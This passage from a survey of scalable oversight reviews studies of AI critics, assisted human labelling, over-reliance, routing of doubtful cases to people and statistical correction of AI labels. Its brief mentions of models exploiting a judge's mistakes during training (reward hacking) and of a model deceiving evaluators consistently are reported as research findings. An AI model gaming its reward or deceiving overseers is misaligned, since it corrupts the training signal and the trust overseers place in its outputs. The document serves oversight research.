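The results match this behaviour. Contractors with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They reported fewer hallucinated flaws and nitpicks than CriticGPT did, though more than contractors working alone. Contractors with CriticGPT balanced thoroughness against false claims better than CriticGPT did by itself at any critique length tested.

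The headline result of OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) is that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that another contractor preferred the assisted critique in 60% of comparisons on natural bugs, where 50% would mean no difference. CriticGPT's unedited critiques were preferred 63% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so human editing made no measurable difference to reviewers' preferences.

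Filtering may matter more for training than these preferences suggest. A programmer can ignore a false comment in an otherwise useful review, but an evaluator who believes one may mark down a correct answer, and the reward model then learns from that label.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also applied CriticGPT to real training data, most of it not code. They had it criticise ChatGPT answers that one annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

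The 24% and 6% rates cover different sets of answers, so they don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as likely to notice a bad answer. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the second annotators in the other test reviewed answers that weren't selected this way. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers and the critic flags 250. Reviewers with critiques would downgrade 24% of those, or 60 answers. Second annotators without critiques would downgrade 6% of all 1,000, which is also 60. Using the critic would find more bad answers only if it flagged more than a quarter of all the answers, and the team does not give that share.

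The flagged answers were probably worse than average, so some reviewers would have downgraded them even if they hadn't read the critique. Others may have downgraded a good answer because they believed a false critique. To separate these effects, the team would have needed to choose at random which reviewers of flagged answers saw the critique, and have someone reliable check the verdicts.

The experiment better supports using a critic to choose what people review again. In the example, the critic leads to the same 60 downgrades with a quarter of the reviews. The team also found that reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and less likely to encounter a hallucinated one when they started with the critiques the team's reward model scored highest.

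### What happens in ordinary code review

Programmers routinely review each other's changes, so researchers can use code review to study assistance outside the labelling of training data. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers, who reviewed short Java and Python programs in which the team had planted 48 problems. Developers started with no review, a review by ChatGPT, or a review that named every planted problem. They believed that an AI had also written this last review.

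Developers who were given a ChatGPT code review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They reported more low-severity issues than developers who worked alone, but no more high-severity ones. They concentrated on the lines the review mentioned, while developers without a review commented on many different parts of the code. A critique can therefore make an evaluator less likely to find problems the critic missed.

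Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. This seriously weakens the hope that better critics will make evaluation faster, since no critic could have named more of the planted problems. But the programs were short (75 to 528 lines), and a good review might save time on a large system.

The lack of improvement on severe issues seems to conflict with CriticGPT's results. This may be because Tufano and colleagues used ChatGPT with a one-sentence request for a detailed review, while OpenAI had trained CriticGPT to find severe bugs.

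Evidence from companies is similarly mixed. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish firm WirelessCar generally preferred a tool that reviewed the code before they did to one that only answered their questions, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 22,000 AI review comments, which found that programmers were more likely to act on comments that proposed specific code. It also cites studies that found AI reviewers can reduce manual effort, but can also add comments without speeding up reviews.

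### False alarms and the cost of checking them

OpenAI has since replaced CriticGPT's approach for its own engineers. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its successor can read all of a project's code and run it. The team found that a reviewer with this access caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines.

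The new reviewer deliberately leaves some problems unmentioned. It should comment only when the following value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes. A comment with a 30% chance of being correct saves an average of 18 − 10 − 3.5 = 4.5 minutes. At 20%, the average is 12 − 10 − 4 = −2 minutes, so the reviewer should not make the comment.

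When the reviewer comments on a code change inside OpenAI, the author revises the code 52.7% of the time. For changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, the figure is 46%. These figures show that engineers find many comments worth acting on, but not that the comments are right. Authors often use the same coding agent to make the revisions.

During training, OpenAI instead lets automated checks raise false alarms so that they miss fewer errors. Those checks take up no human attention and can use extra information about the task. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that a developer should not use the same critic to supply rewards and to assist evaluators, since a critic tuned for rewards may be a poor assistant.

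False alarms can outnumber real findings even when a critic misses very few bugs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of buggy programs, but they also rejected 16% of correct ones when asked to explain the problem and propose a fix. If 10 of 100 programs have bugs, such a reviewer rejects nearly all 10, along with about 14 of the 90 that work. Someone then has to examine about 24 rejections, most of them mistaken. The paper suggests a timed study to find out whether the explanations and fixes save more time than the false alarms waste.

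Checking a comment can also be harder than it looks. In a talk with the same title as the OpenAI article, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz describes hiring very experienced engineers to assess the reviewer's comments. They found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code was not theirs. Trębacz had the same trouble even with familiar code, and sometimes needed an hour to discover that the reviewer had been right. Evaluators of training data nearly always judge work that is not their own, so this difficulty weakens the premise that checking a flaw is much easier than finding it.

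A person supervising a coding agent may not know what to ask about. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people working with coding agents on tasks that contained silent defects, which produce no error message. In one task, the program handled refunds incorrectly. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not have revealed the fault. Some participants found evidence of a defect but did not get it fixed.

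### Choosing between two answers

Most of these experiments measured how many flaws people found, but RLHF mainly needs preference labels. An evaluator might find three more flaws in each answer and still make the same choice as before, so finding more flaws does not necessarily improve the labels.

Saunders and colleagues originally tried to help evaluators with such comparisons. They measured accuracy by agreement with the combined verdict of five people who had worked without help. Critiques made the comparisons faster, and those written by people made them significantly more accurate. The improvement from the model's critiques was small and within the margin of error. The team gave up on comparisons because showing an effect required much more labelling. They chose critique-writing instead, partly because they expected an effect to be easiest to measure there.

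Measuring accuracy against the judgments of unassisted people may have hidden some of the benefit of critiques. If five unassisted people all miss a flaw, an evaluator who notices it with a critic's help will seem wrong.

McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by using programming contest problems, where a set of tests shows which program is correct. Contractors saw one program that passed and one that failed, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. The critiques made no significant difference. The team suspects that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find convincing pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. The critic was also an early version, without the search that later improved CriticGPT. Despite these limitations, this is the most direct test of CriticGPT-style help on labels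 with known answers.

A later experiment was slightly more encouraging. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators. They took the questions from Chinese school mathematics and university English exams, choosing ones that were too hard for most participants. People answered first alone, then with two AI answers, then with two AI critiques of those answers as well, and finally with critiques of the critiques added. The table shows how often they were right.

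| Questions and AI model | Alone | With AI answers | With critiques added | With critiques of critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI answers. The critiques added 1.6 to 7.8 percentage points, or one to five more correct answers on 64 questions. A further layer of critiques made people less accurate in all three cases, although the paper's main idea is that each layer should make judging easier. The critiques did not consistently save time either.

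When the same models chose a final answer after reading the same answers and critiques, they scored 2 to 6 points lower than the participants, so people did add something to the AI's work. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence for amplification.

### Whether assisted labels train a better model

A developer pays for assisted labels in the hope of training a better model. McAleese and colleagues describe the experiment that would test this. One group of contractors would label answers with the help of critiques and another without. The developer would then train a model on each set of labels and compare the code the two models write. McAleese and colleagues did not run the experiment because of the expense, and instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better labels and a better model.

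They also say the assumption could fail because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones that all the evaluators share. Suppose evaluators working alone get 20% of comparisons wrong at random. For every kind of program, 80% of labels still favour the better answer, and the reward model learns to rank answers correctly. Now suppose a critic reduces the error rate to 10%, but all the remaining errors concern one kind of program, which the critic always wrongly faults. The labels are more accurate overall, but the reward model learns the wrong ranking for that kind of program, and reinforcement learning steers the model away from writing good programs of that kind.

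In the 2022 project, Saunders and colleagues also ran an indirect test that needed fewer resources, using human-checked critiques to select answers without training on them. The model wrote two summaries and a critique of each. People judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the team kept the summary that rated better in these judgements. The selected summaries were better than average, so the judgements contained a useful signal.

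However, the model's own flaw detector selected better summaries than people reading critiques did. Selecting from four summaries worked better than selecting from two, but selecting from eight may have worked worse than from four. The results were noisy, but a decline would be a warning for reinforcement learning, which optimizes a training signal much more strongly than choosing among eight summaries does.

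*Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closest to testing the missing step. It trained reward models on labels that people had checked with different amounts of help. The same annotators worked on three similar sets of preference data. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks.

| What annotators had, besides the conversation and two answers | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.4 |
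| AI-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The notes, search engines, code execution and advice from language models | 74.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators began, so the notes alone may have made no difference. The gain from the full set of tools is too large for those earlier differences to explain. But it could have come from looking up facts or running code rather than from the notes, which are closer to a rubric than to a critique. The test also evaluated only the reward model, so it does not show whether a language model trained with it would write better answers.

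A related test in the same project compared people with language models at deciding which preference pairs to keep. The reward model's score rose by 2.3 points when people decided and by 0.1 when language models decided alone. Giving the language models similar examples that people had already labelled raised the score 0.9 points above their unaided result. For these models and this data, human judgement helped, and the AI raters gained part of that benefit from the labelled examples. The team suggests that the AI raters may not have been good enough, so stronger ones might narrow the gap.

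Since then, researchers have used critics in training models, but with an AI judge instead of a human evaluator. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak judge rewards a stronger model, either after seeing only the problem and the answer or after also reading a critic's argument. This is the kind of comparison McAleese and colleagues wanted, and the critic's argument helped. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also reports that training with an opposing critic made the model less likely to exploit its judge's mistakes.

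A side experiment in the second paper shows that a critic can recognise an error and still fail to persuade the judge that it is there. The team trained a critic using the correct answers. When they rewarded it for reaching the correct verdict itself, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Human evaluators may be easier or harder to persuade than this AI judge. There still appears to be no published experiment comparing a model trained on human labels made with critiques to one trained on human labels made without them.

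## Over-reliance, and dividing the judging between people and AI

An evaluator who believes a false critique may repeat its error in a label that is then treated as human judgment. Accepting AI help when it is wrong is called over-reliance, and it can make a person with AI help less accurate than the AI alone. Developers can change the kind of help evaluators get. They can also ask evaluators to judge only the cases where people are likely to do better than the AI.

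### Questioning a model that is usually right

Evaluators often know that a model is good without knowing when it fails. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, put 192 people recruited online in this position. Each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the team asked it directly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They first answered alone, then questioned the model for about seven minutes without using the internet, and answered again.

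Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option. The team hoped this would make them seriously consider that the model's preferred answer might be wrong.

Talking to the model raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. People who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the questions the model got wrong, though, people who had read both arguments did significantly better. They also moved less towards the model's answer. The average shift would take someone from 50% confidence in that answer to 74% after reading both arguments, and to 83% without them. The team had not planned the comparison on wrong answers in advance, so it needs repeating.

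The formula for revised answers, a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c, also describes people who check a model's answers. Participants gave 768 final answers, 192 of them to questions that the model had got wrong. They corrected 72 of those errors, or 37.5%. Their overall score was 71%, so they must have been right on about 473 of the other 576, and wrong on about 18% of the questions the model had got right. At those rates, people improve on a model only if it is right less than 68% of the time.

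The 72 repairs also overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the right answer this time. Another 12 had causes such as a lucky guess or an answer entered by mistake. In the remaining 40, people noticed that the model contradicted itself, or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose false beliefs are consistent, or on one that deceives people competently.

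### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

These participants had little time and could not look anything up. For a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain at $17.50 per question and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. The freelancers first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

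Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its own answer, a mild form of self-critique. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in whether they used "klaku" or "krixa". GPT-4 chose "klaku", and its stated reason was that "krixa" means scream. Its first two suggestions were to look up both words.

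The suggestions did not help. Freelancers who had them scored 73% and those without scored 74%, and neither group beat GPT-4's 75%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse. That difference disappeared in a smaller second wave, in which participants could earn $15 per correct answer.

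Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and someone who checks a few of them may come to trust the conclusion too.

Some of the increase may come from misleading material online, since a question that misleads GPT-4 may also have such material about it, and reading it would make even a careful researcher more confident. To separate this from the effect of GPT-4's answers, the team would have needed a large group who did the same research without seeing those answers. They had only ten such people, who averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 freelancers who saw the AI's answers, and two did worse than nearly all of them. With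 so few people, this doesn't show that the AI's answers held anyone back, but it gives no sign that they helped.

### Why an earlier experiment was more encouraging

The best-known positive result comes from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). Participants could talk to an unreliable model while answering exam questions or questions about a long text, and they did better than either the model or people alone. Bowman's team suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

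Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, people who sent the model more messages were less likely to end up right, which does not fit this explanation. Those who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. In a repetition of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The reading questions showed no such pattern.

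People could have succeeded on the exam questions with a simpler strategy, answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers for certain and the model is right on 70% of every kind of question. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, higher than either would score alone, even though the person never evaluated anything the model wrote. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The reanalysis can't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers.

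*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, across many kinds of work. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, combinations of people and AI performed significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, although experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect either way. Combinations tended to gain when people created content and to lose accuracy when they made decisions, a category that includes labelling answers.

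The meta-analysis also found that adding people to an AI that was better than them usually made the result worse than the AI alone, but that when people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. Similarly, the teams of contractors and CriticGPT wrote critiques that were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. A developer whose AI rater is better overall therefore needs to find the cases where people are still better.

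### Sending the doubtful cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way of finding those cases. The task was to decide whether a sentence from one of Gemini's answers was accurate. Three specially trained people judged each of 1,918 sentences from real use, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks that people had written. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts, and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of usable attempts that produced this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 usable attempts produced the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 0.61.

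The rater was right more often when its attempts agreed, so the team could use that agreement as a measure of confidence for deciding which sentences people should judge. This method, called confidence-based routing, accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a chosen threshold and asks people about everything else. At a threshold of 0.62, people judged 280 sentences, or 15% of the total.

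The AI rater alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 human evaluators, who were recruited online and had no special training in fact-checking, were individually right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of the five or six people who judged each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, though an appendix to the paper gives 84.7%, which is still below the AI. Routing reached 89.3% accuracy, significantly better than the AI alone.

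| Sentences | Number | AI right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | About 1,513 (92%) | Not used |
| AI confidence of 0.62 or less | 280 | About 169 (60.5%) | About 200 (71.3%) |

Taking the AI's verdicts from the first row and people's from the second gives 1,513 + 200 = 1,713 correct verdicts out of 1,918, or 89.3%. Using people's verdicts for the second row instead of the AI's adds about 30 correct verdicts. People were also less accurate on the doubtful sentences, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's.

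The team chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain did not depend on one exact threshold. When the team later collected new human verdicts on the same sentences, routing at 0.62 reached 90.3%.

Routing also leaves about 125 sentences that the AI judged confidently but wrongly, and no evaluator sees them. They make up more than half of the 205 remaining errors. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%. To find these confident errors, a developer has to have people check some of the confident verdicts too.

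### Evidence without a verdict

The next step was to help people with the 280 doubtful sentences, although the AI available to help was less accurate on these than the people were. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. Some groups saw only the AI's web searches, or the searches and the quotations it had selected. Others also saw its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. One group saw two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

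Only searches with selected quotations made people significantly more accurate than no help. The table shows why, giving individual evaluators' average accuracy separately for sentences the AI judged correctly and sentences it judged incorrectly. The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What evaluators saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
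| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Searches and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Searches, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong, even though the team had warned them in several places that the information could mislead them. Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused significant over-reliance. A verdict alone lowered accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, but not significantly.

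Quotations helped evaluators when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A quotation from a reliable page can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, and evaluators who aren't shown that conclusion have to draw their own. CriticGPT-style critiques, by contrast, give evaluators a conclusion about what is wrong with the answer.

The two-sided arguments had less effect than in Recchia's experiment. They did not cause over-reliance, but they also did not help when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was 64.9%. Jain and colleagues note that nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides, and that the group that saw these arguments had twice as much to read as any other, so people may have ignored the arguments.

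Which kind of help is best depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, adding the AI's reasoning and verdict would be better than showing quotations alone once the AI was right on more than 74% of sentences. Above 76%, however, the AI alone would do better than people who had seen its verdict, so showing people the verdict would be the best choice only in the narrow range between the two. Consistent with this estimate, the team later found that varying the kind of help with the AI's confidence did no better than using one kind throughout.

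Paying people for accuracy did not remove over-reliance. The team offered some evaluators a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Without help, evaluators offered the bonus judged 67.1% of the sentences that the AI got wrong correctly, compared with 61.4% for those not offered it. Evaluators who were offered the bonus and saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than evaluators who had the same bonus and no help. Every kind of help also made people take longer per sentence.

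### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues measured the effect of quotations on the final result by collecting enough new ratings to take majority verdicts again. When raters saw searches and quotations, their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and routing reached 91.3% accuracy overall. This was the study's best result, two percentage points above routing without help.

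However, the two figures come from different points in the project. People who had already taken part could join the later run, and people were getting better at the task. In a third wave, individual evaluators without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. Routing to these practised evaluators gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with searches and quotations, which was not a significant improvement. Much of the earlier two-point gain may therefore have come from practice.

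Practised evaluators judged the doubtful sentences less accurately with the most complete help, which showed them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. Individual evaluators were right 70.0% of the time with this help and 74.1% of the time alone. Their own judgement had improved while the AI's accuracy on these sentences was still 60.5%, so following the AI could lower their accuracy more than before.

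A developer therefore can't test a kind of assistance once and rely on the result, because evaluators improve with practice and the AI changes with each new version. To notice when the assistance stops helping, the developer needs a supply of cases with known answers. In this study, establishing those answers took three trained people for every sentence.

### Choosing which preference labels people make

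Jain and colleagues checked facts and did not train a model on the verdicts. Preference labels are harder to divide between people and AI, because there is often no correct answer to measure the AI rater's confidence against. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) instead look for doubtful labels by checking each label against the pattern in all the others.

Their method starts with GPT-4o choosing the better answer in every pair. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. For each pair, the method calculates

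gap = r(answer the label prefers) − r(answer the label rejects)

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2.5 and the other 0.5, the gap is 2, so the label fits what the reward model learned from the rest of the data. If it scores the preferred answer 0.4 and the other 0.6, the gap is −0.2. Either the pair has no clear winner by the standards the reward model learned, or GPT-4o chose wrongly.

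The method sorts all pairs by their gaps and treats them differently:

- It keeps GPT-4o's labels where the gap is large and positive.
- It reverses labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone, because they are very likely to be wrong.
- It sends people the pairs just above those.

A new reward model then trains on the human labels and on the AI labels that seem safest. Each human label appears several times in the training data, since a few hundred corrections would otherwise have little influence among thousands of AI labels. The new model produces new gaps, people label another batch, and the process repeats. To save more work, Xu and colleagues run these rounds on only a quarter of the data and use the last reward model to label the rest.

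On Anthropic's collection of conversations, the reward model's accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% when people labelled 6% as many pairs as full human labelling would need. On Reddit summaries, labelling 7% as many raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. For the same number of human labels, the gain from the selected pairs was 16 times as large as from randomly chosen pairs for conversations, and five times as large for summaries.

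Human labels were necessary. Five rounds on conversations without them raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while the full method reached 87.7% under the same settings. But human labels were not enough by themselves. Five rounds of human labelling reached only 75.8% when the team neither repeated the human labels nor removed doubtful AI labels.

Xu and colleagues then trained language models on each set of labels. The table shows how often these models' answers beat those of a model not yet trained on preferences.

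| Source of labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted labelling did better than full human labelling, which the team attributes to removing noisy labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so they don't show that people would prefer the answers. The differences for summaries are also small.

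The reward model's accuracy of 88% is surprisingly high. In OpenAI's summarisation project, two labelers agreed on 72% of comparisons. If their mistakes were independent and equally common, each chose the better summary about 83% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would match only about 83% of such labels. The higher score suggests that the test labels were more consistent than ordinary human judgements. Working evaluators, who would see mostly the doubtful pairs, might therefore correct fewer of GPT-4o's mistakes.

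If the result carried over, human labels would be needed for only 7% of OpenAI's 60,000 summary comparisons from 2019. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues calculated, those would cost $5,460, plus at most $1,200 for AI labels, compared with $78,000 for human labels on all 60,000. The human labels would probably cost more than average, because hard pairs take longer to judge.

### Other ways to spend a small human budget

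Self-critique can also select which labels people check. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model criticises AI-made annotations to find likely errors. If the AI labels 85% of items correctly, a perfect critic would send people exactly the other 15%. Real critics miss some errors, so models trained on the resulting data did slightly worse than they could have. Adding a 10% buffer to the number of human checks nearly closed this gap on four of six datasets and reduced it on the other two. The developer still has to know the AI's error rate to set the number of checks, and measuring that rate also takes human labels.

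Savings are smaller when the labels must be as good as human ones throughout. *CoAnnotating* (2023) divided general annotation work between people and ChatGPT according to how uncertain ChatGPT was. This cut the cost of sorting news articles by topic, a fairly easy task, by about a third without the labels falling below human quality.

| Method | Task | Human work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Checking facts | 15% of sentences | 89.3% right, compared with 87.7% for AI alone |
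| Xu and colleagues | Preferences between conversations | 6% of labels | Reward model accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for AI labels |
| Xu and colleagues | Preferences between summaries | 7% of labels | Reward model accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 78.8% for AI labels |
| *CoAnnotating* | Sorting news by topic | Costs cut by 33% | Human-level accuracy |
| *ACT as Human* | Six annotation datasets | The AI's error rate plus a 10% buffer | Gap nearly closed on four datasets |

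All of these methods treat the human label as correct, but they mostly send people the hard cases, on which people are also less reliable. In the DeepMind study, the evaluators' majority judgment was wrong on 29% of the sentences sent to them. The system in *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which selects product annotations for human review at an e-commerce company, has the same limitation. The paper acknowledges that human labels can be inconsistent when a rule is subjective.

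Statisticians approach the choice of comparisons by asking how much each label would teach the reward model. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues explain that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a label grows with how much the two answers differ in the features the reward model uses. It is also proportional to

p × (1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers the first answer. This equals 0.25 when p is 0.5, and 0.0475 when p is 0.95. Other things being equal, a label on an evenly balanced pair therefore carries about five times as much information as one on a pair with an obvious winner. The same reasoning can help choose who should label a pair, since some evaluators are more consistent than others.

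*Skywork-Reward-V2* used human labels to find the reward model's weak points, then added more AI labels there. People first labelled a set of pairs to a high standard, and the team tested the reward model on them. For each pair, the system retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs if the model had chosen the wrong answer. Otherwise it retrieved up to 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the model's probability for the right answer. For example, a correct choice with p = 0.7 would add up to three pairs.

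Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After eight rounds, *Skywork-Reward-V2* had about a million pairs. A larger, fully automatic stage filtered tens of millions more, using the resulting reward model and another trained only on human-checked labels. The finished dataset contained 26 million pairs. This method lets one human label influence many AI labels, which saves much work but also spreads any mistake in the original label.

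### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Routing is meant to find the individual labels that are wrong. A developer can instead estimate how AI labels differ from human labels on average and subtract the difference. Suppose an AI rater prefers the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. People and the AI then each label the same 500 similar pairs. The AI prefers the longer answer in 72% of them and people in 59%, so the AI overstates the preference by an estimated 13 points. The corrected figure for the full set is 70 − 13 = 57%.

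Simply adding the 500 human labels to the 100,000 AI labels would change the figure from 70% to 69.9%. This is one reason pooling the two kinds of label does little to remove a shared bias. In the Google experiment on RLAIF, pooled labels did no better than human labels alone.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this kind of correction to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model favours an answer that the label rejects. The corrected version is

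corrected loss = average loss on AI-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The first average covers the many pairs that only the AI has labelled, and the last covers the few that both the AI and a human evaluator have labelled. When they agree on a pair, the two losses in the brackets are equal and the pair contributes nothing. When they disagree, the pair shifts training away from the AI's choice and towards the evaluator's.

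The weight w is needed because the human-labelled answers may come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones, as they do when a developer reuses an older public dataset. It depends on how likely each model is to write the two answers in a pair. If the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers is twice as likely as the other model to write each answer, the pair gets a weight of 2 × 2 = 4. If it is far less likely to write them, the weight is close to zero.

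The more often the AI agrees with people, the more human labelling this saves. In the example, an estimate from the 500 human labels alone would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the AI agreed with people on 78% of pairs, as PaLM 2 did for summaries, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 2.0 points, as precise as an estimate from about 600 human labels alone. At 85% agreement, it would be as precise as one from about 900. These figures apply to estimating one average, not to training a model, but they show that a correction can remove bias without saving many labels.

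Xia and colleagues tested their methods on writing with a positive or negative tone, summaries and short conversations. Models trained with these methods did better than models trained on mixed labels, and nearly as well as models trained as if every pair had a reliable label. Where no human labels were available, the team used a model's judgements instead, so part of the evidence is about differences between two AI raters rather than between AI and people.

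Researchers already use corrections like this to analyse large collections of text. One test in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compares hate speech on different websites, using AI labels for all 2,974 comments and human labels for 300. The paper's method uses the AI's probabilities instead of only its final choices, much as Constitutional AI used soft labels, and this makes the estimates more accurate.

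A correction can remove only the biases that appear in the human-labelled pairs. If the 500 pairs include no legal questions, an AI rater's preference for confident but wrong legal answers stays in the labels. Common biases will probably appear in a random sample, but a rare kind of question may contribute only one or two of the 500 pairs, too few to measure the rater's bias on such questions separately.

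## What a critic cannot supply

Routing and statistical correction both assume that when a human label and an AI label differ, the human label is right. That assumption becomes less reliable as AI critics improve. If a model criticises better than the people who would check it, a developer could replace those people entirely without losing anything. A study from October 2026 provides the best evidence so far for this argument.

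### Reviews that beat paid experts

A peer review is a long critique of difficult work. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares human and AI reviews of 124 manuscripts. University researchers submitted the manuscripts to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives authors feedback before they send a paper to a journal. The service pays outside experts well, tells them to read the whole paper, and asks for at least a page and a half of constructive comments. It collected 134 of these expert reviews between 2019 and 2026, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality.

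Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript both with only the instructions for human reviewers and with a specially written prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The AI reviews written with web search won 132 of 134 comparisons, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, GPT-5.5's choice changed with the order.

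Three former journal editors also judged ten random pairs each, without knowing which review came from an AI, and chose the AI review 26 times out of 30. With so few judgements, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

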